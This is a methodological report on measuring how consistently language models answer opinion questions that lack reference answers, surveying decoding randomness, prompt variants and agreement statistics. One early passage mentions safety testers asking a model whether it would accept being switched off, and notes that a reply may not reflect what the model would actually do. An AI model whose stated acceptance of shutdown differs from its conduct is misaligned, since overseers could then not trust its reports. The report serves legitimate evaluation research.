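# Measuring the Consistency of Language Model Answers When No Reference Answer Exists

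## What does consistency mean when there is no right answer?

Consistency is the degree to which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gives answers that agree with each other when somebody asks it the same question more than once. For questions of fact, researchers usually start by measuring accuracy, the fraction of a model's answers that match a reference answer. They can't do this for a question such as "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?", an example from *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), because thoughtful people disagree about it and no answer key exists. A poll can't supply one because it only measures what people think. Researchers can still test whether a model that answers "yes" today also answers "yes" tomorrow, or when they reword the question.

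In this report, an item is one question or statement for a model, whatever its wording. A prompt is the exact text the model receives. A prompt variant is one wording or layout of an item, meant to ask the same thing as the item's other variants. A run is one independent call to a model with a given prompt.

Researchers who attribute values to models depend on consistency most directly. Saying that a model favours euthanasia assumes that it would have given the same answer under another reasonable wording, so Moore and colleagues treat consistency as a necessary condition for having a value. Survey simulators, who use a model in place of human respondents (for instance by instructing it to answer like a Democrat), need to know that their percentages do not depend on the layout of the questionnaire. When safety testers ask a model whether it would accept being switched off, there is a desired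 answer, but they cannot check the reply against what the model would actually do. A reply that changes with the phrasing is poor evidence of what it would do. Ordinary users who ask for a judgment typically see only one run of one wording. According to Moore and colleagues, Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that inconsistent advice from models can affect users' moral judgments.

More consistency is not always better. A simulated population in which everybody gives the same answer is a bad simulation.

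### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, give the standard formula that turns these scores into probabilities:

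p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how concentrated the probability is on the highest-scoring token. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose the euthanasia question allows only "Yes" and "No", and the model assigns them scores of 2 and 1. The formula then gives the following.

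| Temperature | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The model and its scores are the same in every row, but at temperature 1, two people who ask the same question will get opposite answers about four times in ten. Such differences between answers to an identical prompt are called run-to-run variation. A single run doesn't show how large the variation is, because a "Yes" looks the same whether its probability was 0.73 or 0.99. If the model writes out some reasoning before it answers, each token of the reasoning is also sampled at random, and one early word can change the rest of the argument.

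Lowering the temperature towards zero concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually just takes the highest-scoring token every time. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no random draw, so in principle it should return the same text for the same prompt.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a test in which an open-weight Qwen3 model was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens,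 New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause is a combination of computer arithmetic and the way companies run their servers. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software adds the same numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can produce slightly different token scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet. This usually has no effect on the text, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text then follows from that choice. When He substituted routines that keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The routines were slower, and in a separate test with a smaller model, they increased the time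 for a job from 26 seconds to 42. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that the fix has begun to appear in serving software.

Eighty different biographies of Feynman can make many of the same claims, and a one-word answer has much less room to vary. But numerical noise may still affect answers to opinion questions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which studied token probabilities across several processors, batch sizes and models, found that this noise hardly matters for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but matters a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8, the range that applies when a model is nearly split on an item. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) found that in models that reason at length, rounding differences in early tokens can grow into quite different chains of reasoning, even under greedy decoding.

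Some leading models no longer let developers set the temperature to zero. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out temperature whenever the model's reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol offer no way to turn reasoning off. Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's migration guide. Researchers cannot switch off run-to-run variation in these models, so they have to measure it by repeating the prompt.

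### Ways of asking again

Asking again can mean several things, and a changed answer does not mean the same thing in each case. The table lists these cases for the euthanasia item. Its two alternative questions come from Moore and colleagues.

| What changes | Example | What may lie behind a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The identical prompt, sent again | Run-to-run variation |
| Wording | "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" | Sensitivity to phrasing, or a slight change of meaning |
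| Layout | "No" listed before "Yes", or a free essay in place of listed options | A preference for a position in the list, or for a format |
| Language | The same question in German | Imperfect translation, or answers that depend on language |
| The question itself | "Do you believe that euthanasia should be legalized?" | Possibly a coherent view, since this is another item |
| The day | The identical prompt a month later | A change to the model or to the software around it |
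| The model | The identical prompt, sent to another company's model | Two models that differ, each perhaps quite stable |

Every row below the first also contains run-to-run variation. If a model answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to another, the difference may be due to the wording or to chance. The wording effect is the part of the difference that repeating the same prompt would not have produced.

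Deciding whether two wordings mean the same thing takes judgment. Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write paraphrases, then read the English ones themselves. They rejected three of the 657 on controversial topics because the meaning had subtly changed. In one pair, the first question was whether the government "should" provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the second was whether doing so is the government's "responsibility". A person could say yes to the first and no to the second. Answers to related questions can reasonably differ even more, because someone can oppose euthanasia morally but see no reason to ban it. For this reason, Moore and colleagues expected less agreement between related questions than between paraphrases.

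Differences between answers given at different times are harder to interpret, because an outsider cannot see what has changed in the system. Hydari and Iqbal list several things that can change an answer even when the visible request stays the same, including a new model version, retrieved documents and stored memories from earlier conversations. In the last two cases, the model receives a different prompt even if the user types the same words.

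### Reliability and validity

Two terms from measurement theory, reliability and validity, help us judge the value of a consistent answer. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement would come out the same under other acceptable conditions. Validity is whether the measurement captures what people say it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable but always wrong. It shows 72 every time a 70-kilo person steps on it, and weighing that person again on the same scale will never reveal the error. A scale that shows 66, then 75, then 69 for the same person is unreliable. Its readings average the correct 70, but no single reading is much use.

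The owner of the first scale can detect its error by weighing something of known weight. The euthanasia question has no reference answer to check against, and consistent answers to it can have a trivial cause. A model that always picks the first option listed would score perfectly when the same prompt is repeated, but its answer would change every time the options were swapped.

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) included a baseline that ignores the question and always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. It was 100% consistent across paraphrases but right only 23% of the time, and the consistency score alone would not have revealed the low accuracy.

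For opinions, three claims need to be kept separate. If a model answers "yes" to the euthanasia item in all of a hundred runs over twenty wordings, that is good evidence that its answers are stable, at least under those conditions. The claim that the answers express a lasting disposition of the model is about validity, and it needs other evidence, for example that the same leaning appears when the model advises a patient's family. The hundred matching answers have no bearing on the ethical claim that euthanasia is acceptable.

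Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Estimating LLM Consistency* that consistency may help predict accuracy but is a separate property of a model and a prompt together. They collected ten responses to each of 100 prompts from three small open-weight models and had 2,976 people rate how similar pairs of responses were in meaning. The usual automatic scores matched these ratings poorly, so the consistency score needs validating too. This problem would arise with essays about euthanasia, though it hardly affects one-word answers.

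### From factual questions to opinion surveys

Early research on consistency in language models dealt largely with facts. Elazar and colleagues wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as which network first broadcast a television series. They gave models sentences with a blank, for example that *Homeland* "premiered on" or "originally aired on" some network, and counted how often two patterns for the same kind of fact drew the same answer. The models were BERT and its relatives, which fill in blanks rather than converse. Depending on the model, between 50% and 61% of pairs agreed, even though the researchers had made the task easier by restricting the answers to a list of suitable names. Agreement was higher for facts a model had evidently learned. For the larger BERT model, it was 65% when at least one pattern drew the correct answer and 48% when none did. *Factual Consistency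 of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) found considerably lower consistency in other languages than in English.

These models are obsolete, but newer ones show the same effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 later models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family. Average accuracy mostly changed by no more than five percentage points, but up to 23% of questions went from right to wrong or the reverse once the answers to the paraphrases were pooled. Faghih and colleagues attributed the changes to wording because they had used deterministic decoding. But the Feynman test shows how much answers can vary even at temperature zero, so for the commercial models, which run on shared servers, some of the 23% may be run-to-run variation.

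Researchers began measuring language models' opinions systematically in 2023. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They read the probability each model gave to each answer letter instead of sampling answers, so a single call yielded a whole distribution. (OpenAI's current interface withholds these probabilities when reasoning is on, so this method can't be used on GPT-6 Astra.) Because the questions have no correct answers, they compared the models' answers with those of the American public and 60 groups within it. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and it treats "a great deal" as closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all".

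On most topics, the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 for agreement with liberals and 0.66 with the very conservative, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues also examined consistency, which they defined as whether a model's answers align with the same group across topics. The answers did not always do so, since models that leaned liberal overall expressed conservative views on religion. In a footnote, they declined to attribute opinions to the models and described the answers as reflecting the opinions of the people involved in designing the models.

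They did repeat the analysis with other prompt templates and with the options in another order, and their conclusions held. This is more reassuring about the averages than about any single item, because individual answers can change while averages stay the same, as happened for Faghih and colleagues. According to Moore and colleagues, Röttger and colleagues argued in 2024 that earlier work had tested too little for robustness, and found several models fairly inconsistent across paraphrases and between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In the same year, Moore and colleagues found large models relatively consistent on both counts. They measured the distance between the probabilities that a model gives to the options, so a move from 51% "yes" to 49% counts as almost no change, even though the model's most probable answer is different.

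## How are answers turned into a consistency score?

Two researchers with the same data can disagree about whether a model is consistent if they use different scores. A small example shows how the common scores work and where they differ.

Suppose a researcher gives a model the euthanasia item in ten prompt variants, runs each variant once, and allows the answers "yes", "no" and "neither". The model answers "yes" seven times, "no" twice and "neither" once.

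### Scores for a single item

The majority share is the fraction of answers that match the most frequent one, here 7/10 = 0.70. It is easy to explain, but it doesn't reflect how the other three answers are divided. It also tends to be too high when there are few answers. A model that picks "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability usually doesn't produce exactly five of each in ten runs, so its majority share averages 0.62 rather than 0.50.

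Pairwise agreement is the chance that two of the answers, drawn at random, are the same. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, a paper on training models to be less sensitive to wording, compute it from the number of times n_c that each answer c occurs among V prompt variants:

P = Σ_c n_c (n_c − 1) / (V (V − 1))

Ten answers form 90 ordered pairs. Of these, 7 × 6 = 42 consist of two "yes" answers and 2 × 1 = 2 of two "no" answers. The single "neither" matches no other answer, so the score is 44/90 = 0.49. The formula has no upward bias (the coin-tossing model averages exactly 0.50), which is why the score looks low for a model that gives the same answer seven times in ten.

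Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. With p_c as the fraction of answers that are c, the formula is

H = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

Entropy is 0 bits when all answers are the same and reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of options, when answers are spread evenly across the options. In the example, "yes" contributes 0.36, "no" 0.46 and "neither" 0.33, for a total of about 1.16 bits.

*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) defines sensitivity as the entropy divided by its maximum, so the score runs from 0 to 1 for any number of options. Calculating it requires no reference answers. In the example, sensitivity is 1.16/1.58 = 0.73.

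| Answers (yes / no / neither) | Majority share | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 / 3 / 0 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 7 / 2 / 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The last two rows show that the scores can rank models differently. The model that splits five to five is less consistent by majority share and pairwise agreement, but more consistent by entropy, because it uses only two of the three answers. Neither ranking is wrong, but pairwise agreement is the better score for judging how often a user would get a different answer.

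All of these numbers depend on what counts as an answer. If the researcher drops "neither" as a missing reply, the majority share rises to 0.78 and pairwise agreement to 0.61, although the model's answers are the same. Sensitivity also depends on the number of options offered. If the questionnaire had offered five options instead of three, the same ten answers would have scored 0.50 instead of 0.73, even if the model never chose the two extra options. Comparing sensitivity between a yes/no question and a five-point scale is therefore risky.

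Errica and colleagues tested their score on classification tasks, with 30 rewordings of each task description. In one task, Llama 3 sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for. The ten questions with the highest sensitivity were all about dates, such as when the telephone was invented, and the model put them in the right class ("number") in only 152 of 300 attempts. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt explaining that dates count as numbers, this rose to 259. They needed the correct labels to confirm the improvement, but not to find the sensitive questions. A researcher could use the score in the same way to find ambiguous opinion items, and then rewrite them rather than attribute the inconsistency to the model.

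The name "sensitivity" promises too much, though. The score pools the answers to all wordings, so a model that tosses a coin under every wording alike gets a high score even if wording has no effect on it whatsoever. Errica and colleagues avoided most of this by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the random seed, which is not possible with some current models. (They also define a score called consistency, which compares answers to different examples of the same class. It requires correct class labels, so it is no use for opinions.)

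A model that always gives the same answer, like the baseline of Elazar and colleagues, gets a perfect result on every score in the table. Hejabi and colleagues warn about such collapsed models and therefore report task performance next to agreement. In their test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, a small Qwen model gave matching labels for 85% of pairs of prompt variants. But its F1 score, which measures how well it detected one of the two categories on a scale from 0 to 100, was only 11, as one would expect from a model that gives almost everything the same label.

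Without a reference answer, consistency can't be compared with accuracy. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar case in which models guess which emoji belonged to a tweet, a matter of taste that does have an answer key. It measures consistency as the majority share, the fraction of five runs that give the most common answer, and subtracts accuracy. The gap was 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.39 for GPT-4o, which the paper describes as being confidently wrong. Part of the gap comes from how the scores are calculated, since the majority share of five answers can't fall below 0.20 while accuracy can fall to zero. A model that repeatedly prefers a different emoji from the one in the key also hasn't made much of a mistake.

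### Scores for two conditions

Researchers often want to know whether answers differ between two conditions, such as two wordings or two dates. The flip rate is the fraction of items whose answer changes. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' output, reports the complement, the fraction of items with the same answer under both wordings. Elazar and colleagues had earlier used that measure for answers about facts.

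With more than two wordings, the flip rate depends on which one serves as the reference. For the euthanasia item, three of the nine rewordings changed the answer if the researcher's original wording was one of the seven that got a "yes", but all nine did if it was the one that got "neither". Comparing every wording with every other removes this dependence, and the average flip rate is then one minus the pairwise agreement, or 0.51.

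The flip rate treats all changes alike, whether a model moved from 51% to 49% or from 99% to 1%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Moore and colleagues used for value questions, compares whole distributions of answers instead. If P and Q are the distributions under the two conditions and M is their average, it can be written as

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

The divergence is how much mixing the two sets of answers increases the entropy. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0, and two with no answer in common have a divergence of 1 bit. If a second model answered the ten variants with 5 "yes", 4 "no" and 1 "neither", its divergence from the first would be 0.04 bits.

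| Probability of "yes" under wording A | Under wording B | Most probable answer | JS divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | Changes | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | Stays the same | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | Changes | 1 |

Either score alone can mislead. The change in the top row may matter most when an AI system makes a single decision, such as whether to approve a request. The middle row shows the larger change in how strongly a model favors an answer, which a flip rate based on the most probable answer would miss.

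Measuring divergence requires good estimates of the answer probabilities. When a company withholds these, the researcher has to estimate them by repeating each prompt many times. If the samples are small, they can appear to diverge even when they come from the same model. For example, two batches of ten answers from the coin-tossing model differ by 0.04 bits on average, as much as the two models compared above.

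To compare more than two wordings, Moore and colleagues find the central distribution, which has the smallest average divergence from all the others, and average the distances from it. A complete reversal on a two-option question scores only about 0.46, and the maximum for three options is about 0.56. A score of 0.23 on a two-option question is therefore half of the largest possible value, but a reader who assumes that the scale goes up to 1 will take it for a small inconsistency.

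### Correcting for chance

Two sets of answers can agree by accident. If a model answers "yes" to nearly everything, its answers under two wordings will mostly match even if the few exceptions fall on items at random. Cohen's kappa, which researchers developed to compare two human raters, tries to remove this accidental part:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated but each kept its proportions of "yes" and "no". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

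Suppose a model answers 100 items under two wordings. The answer is "yes" both times on 96 items, changes from "yes" to "no" on two, and changes from "no" to "yes" on two. The observed agreement is 0.96. Under each wording, 98% of the answers are "yes", so the expected agreement is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608), or about −0.02, which is worse than chance even though 96 of the 100 answers stayed the same.

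| Yes both times | Flips | No both times | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2 each way | 0 | 0.96 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| 48 | 2 each way | 48 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 100 | none | 0 | 1.00 | Undefined | 1.00 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives a nearly identical case, with raw agreement of 0.90 and a kappa of −0.05. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect becomes noticeable once one answer accounts for more than about 60% of the total. It also appears in research on prompts. In *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), two people checked machine-written paraphrases and agreed on 92% of those for one set of tasks, but kappa was only 0.49 because most of the paraphrases were fine.

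Several alternatives work better in such cases. AC1, in the last column of the table, uses an estimate of chance agreement that becomes small when nearly all answers fall into one category. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which also comes to 0.96 for the 96 items.

The kappa of −0.02 is still informative. The model said "no" only four times and never twice to the same item, so the data contain no evidence that its "no" answers depend on the content of the items. Raw agreement measures how likely an answer is to stay the same, while kappa measures whether the model reproducibly tells one item from another. A model that says "yes" to everything has perfect raw agreement, but its kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa is therefore a useful warning about collapsed models, which score well on the other measures. It is sensible to report both kappa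 and raw agreement, along with the counts behind them. Bellibatlu and colleagues print kappa next to every raw figure, whereas Hejabi and colleagues left it out because of the paradox.

Cohen's kappa handles two sets of answers. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number, with the average pairwise agreement as P_o and the pooled proportions of the answers as the basis of P_e. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

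α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed and D_e the expected disagreement. It copes with missing answers, and it can take account of distance, so that a move from 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale counts for less than a move from 4 to 10. Neither escapes the paradox, which *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes as common to all measures of this type. For the 96 items, both come to about −0.02. They also need several items. On the euthanasia item alone, alpha would be zero however the ten answers were divided between options, because the same ten answers determine both the observed and the expected disagreement.

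Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, built a general tool based on alpha. They had GPT-3.5 classify texts that political scientists study, for example deciding whether a Republican or a Democrat wrote a tweet. One version of their score compares 30 runs of the same prompt. Another compares paraphrases of the prompt, which a separate program makes looser and looser until some are garbled. The researcher can then see whether the classifications become inconsistent while the instructions are still clear or only once they stop making sense.

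Across twelve tasks, the score for repeating the same prompt was mostly above 0.8, which is conventionally considered very good agreement. On some tasks, the score dropped quickly under even mild paraphrasing. Guessing how a voter would vote from a profile without party or ideology was among the least stable tasks. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, did little better on it, which suggests that the profiles contained too little information. Barrie and colleagues use 0.8 as a threshold for inspecting the prompt rather than as a pass mark.

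A mismatch in answer format caused one of the low scores. In a task with numbered categories, the model sometimes wrote that a text was about the environment instead of giving that category's code, 40. The program counted this as a disagreement even though the classification was the same.

### Answers in free text

All the scores above need a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. This is a bigger problem for essays, because two essays are almost never identical. Researchers either measure how similar the texts are or sort them into groups before scoring.

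The oldest measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words, which is a poor guide to whether two answers express the same opinion. "Euthanasia is morally acceptable" and "Euthanasia is not morally acceptable" differ by one word and score 0.89 out of 1 on a simple measure of word overlap. Other measures compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. This accounts for synonyms, but two essays on the same subject can have similar embeddings even if they take opposite sides.

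Entailment models are better suited to this. Such a model estimates whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other, and applying the entropy formula to the groups gives a score called semantic entropy. A language model can also judge whether two answers agree. According to Hejabi and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues did this in 2024 and then computed the fraction of agreeing pairs and the fraction of responses in the largest agreeing group. These are pairwise agreement and majority share, based on the judge's decisions instead of exact matches.

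Wu and colleagues measured how well some of these measures match human perception in a user study. They collected ten responses per prompt, which form 45 pairs. At least five people rated the similarity of each distinct pair on a six-point scale, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest. A prompt's consistency is the average similarity of its pairs, which is pairwise agreement with degrees of similarity instead of yes or no.

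For individual pairs, all four automatic measures had rank correlations with the human ratings between 0.71 and 0.75 (1 would mean the same order). The embedding method, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, did only slightly better than counting shared words. Averaging over all the comparisons for a response raised the embedding method's correlation to 0.80, higher than that of semantic entropy. Results were considerably better for questions about a short story than for prompts that real users sent to chatbots. For Llama's responses, the embedding method reached 0.91 on the stories but 0.70 on the users' prompts.

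Wu and colleagues also combined 16 statistics of the token probabilities into a score that requires only one response. This score did as well as the embeddings, but it first had to be fitted to human ratings, and it cannot be used with models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

A correlation of 0.8 is good enough to tell broadly which of a hundred prompts draw the most varied responses, but not to decide whether a particular pair of essays agrees. The study also tested general similarity of meaning rather than agreement on a disputed question, and the human raters agreed with each other only moderately (alpha of 0.72). For opinions, it is safer to have people or a judge label each essay as "supports", "opposes" or "neither" and then apply the scores for fixed answers.

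### When the scoring method creates the inconsistency

A dispute about accuracy tests showed how much the scoring method matters. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent layouts, although the median difference over ten layouts was 7.5 points across models and tasks.

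Mizrahi and colleagues then tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrased instructions. On one task, a model ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. Both papers concluded that testing with a single prompt is unreliable.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the scoring was at fault. Sclar and colleagues had mostly checked which of the allowed answers the model gave the highest probability. Mizrahi and colleagues had required an exact match with the expected text on many tasks. Exact matching marks "fifty years" wrong if the answer key has "50 years", so a prompt change that makes the model switch from one form to the other looks like a loss of ability.

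To test this, they ran four small open models and three models from OpenAI and Google on six benchmarks. They used GPT-4o to write twelve prompt templates for the multiple-choice benchmarks and twelve for each of the others, varying the instructions, option labels and requested answer format. They scored the answers in the traditional way and also with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response and judged whether the response matched the correct answer.

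Under traditional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Model rankings also became more stable on most benchmarks. The exception was MATH, where traditional scoring already matched algebraically equivalent answers, so the judge had little to correct.

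| Benchmark | Rank correlation between templates, traditional scoring | Same models, judge | Sampled questions with the same human verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | Not available | 0.81 | 88% |

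Using the judge reduced the standard deviation for Llama-2 from 0.14 to 0.02. Llama-2 belongs to the generation of models that Sclar and colleagues studied, so the improvement does not depend on recent models being more robust. This is good evidence that traditional scoring exaggerated the effect of wording on accuracy, though Hua and colleagues did not rescore the earlier experiments.

The last column of the table is less reassuring. Three students checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, with each question answered by one model under all twelve templates. Across the six benchmarks, they gave the same verdict, right or wrong, under every template for 73% of the questions. On GPQA, which consists of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. Hua and colleagues present these figures as support for their view that templates hardly matter, but correctness changed at least once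 for about a quarter of all the questions and nearly half of those in GPQA. Such changes may not show up in average accuracy, as happened in the study by Faghih and colleagues.

Unanimity over twelve templates is a strict standard. If each verdict had an independent 1 in 40 chance of differing from the usual one, only 74% of questions would be unanimous. However, equal verdicts do not imply equal answers. A model that picks wrong option A under one template and wrong option C under another counts as unchanged, and a model that fails most of a benchmark will get many unanimous verdicts of "wrong". The euthanasia item has no wrong answers to group together in this way, so "yes" and "no" are simply different answers. The 73% therefore does not estimate how often a model's opinions would stay the same when questions are reworded.

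The warning about formats still applies to measuring opinions. Researchers should check whether "Option 2", "(B)" and "No, I don't think so" are all recorded as the same answer, and should count refusals and unreadable replies separately from changed answers. The warning also applies to reading option probabilities, as Santurkar and colleagues and Moore and colleagues did, because traditional scoring of the multiple-choice benchmarks relied on such probabilities and gave the least stable results.

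The judge's success carries over less well when there is no reference answer, because it had the correct answer in front of it. Deciding whether "fifty years" matches "50 years" is much easier than deciding whether an essay full of qualifications supports euthanasia. Without a reference answer, the judge is also itself sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues criticize Hua and colleagues on this point. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two versions of the grading instructions, and found that rewording the instructions reduced agreement on all four of their tasks, even after allowing for run-to-run variation. Agreement fell most when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, about three times as much as on the next most affected task. Asking a judge for one of a few labels is probably safer than asking for a rating.

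Smaller experiments have had similar results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two versions of a judge's instructions led to the same majority verdict on eight of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and seven of ten for GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions is a very small sample, and the versions differed in more than wording, since one also asked for step-by-step work. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a larger study, found that verdicts varied more between paraphrased instructions than between human annotators, and that combining several versions of the instructions helped considerably.

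The judge's errors can lower or raise the consistency score. Suppose a model supports euthanasia in every essay, and the judge independently mislabels each one as opposed with probability 0.05. Two essays then receive the same label with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so a perfectly consistent model appears to contradict itself in almost one pair out of ten. If instead the essays are all cautious and the judge labels them all "neither", the model appears perfectly consistent even if half of the essays lean one way and half the other. Having people label a sample of the essays would expose both errors.

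## Which changes to a prompt move a model's stated opinions?

Replacing a word with a synonym rarely changes a model's answer to an opinion question, but reordering the answer options often does. Two researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model's consistency if one rewords the questions and the other reorders the options.

### How researchers make prompt variants

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) sorts the prompt changes that earlier researchers had tried into seven types. The table shows each type applied to the prompt "Is euthanasia morally acceptable? Choose one option", followed by "A. Yes" and "B. No".

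| Type of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Choose one option" becomes "Which option would you select?" |
| Synonyms | "acceptable" becomes "permissible" |
| Spelling noise | "euthanasia" becomes "euthansia" |
| Logically equivalent form | "Choose one option" becomes "Choose no more and no fewer than one option" |
| Layout | Both options on one line, or a dash in place of a full stop |
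| Option labels | "A" and "B" become "1" and "2", or two rare symbols |
| Option order | "No" comes before "Yes" |

Software can change a prompt's layout, labels and order without rewording the question. Researchers usually use another language model for rewording. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol received the incomplete opening of a survey question without its answer options, misread it, and wrote five versions that did not fit those options. The researchers therefore included the options in their request and had a model check whether the options still made sense as answers. This check detects questions that no longer fit their options, but not changes in meaning that leave the options usable. For example, a rewording from "Should euthanasia be legal?" to "Is euthanasia legal?" would pass, because "yes" and "no" answer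 both questions.

### Who decides whether two wordings ask the same thing?

Researchers often decide without outside help whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original question. For *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each. One of the two researchers checked all 1,000 paraphrases and found that about 7% needed corrections. In their published example, the original question is whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase asks whether it would be "fair" to make university accessible "without financial burden", and another asks whether students should have the "right" to attend without paying fees. A person could favour free tuition without thinking that anyone has a right to it, and students who pay no tuition still have living costs. A model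 that answers these questions differently may therefore have understood them well.

Moore and colleagues also asked 546 outside annotators whether sets of paraphrases of their Chinese, German and Japanese questions were all "asking the same thing". The annotators rated them as equivalent significantly more often than chance. That is a low standard, because a set could meet it even if many annotators disagreed.

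People can respond differently to logically equivalent wordings. Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that more people will decline to allow something than will agree to forbid it, even though the law allows whatever it does not forbid. Forbidding sounds harsh and active, while declining to allow may only mean withholding approval. Someone who is uneasy about euthanasia can therefore answer "no" to both "Should the law allow euthanasia?" and "Should the law forbid euthanasia?" A model that does the same may be reproducing an ordinary feature of human language rather than failing at logic.

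One way to deal with this is to check whether people change their answers too. Moore and colleagues gave 81 people one question on each controversial topic, along with all its paraphrases. Large models were at least as consistent as these people. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because most models' scores are based on option probabilities, and a small shift in those barely changes the score. For people, the researchers had only the chosen answer, so an undecided person who switched from "yes" to "no" counted as a complete reversal.

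### Are opinions less stable than answers about facts?

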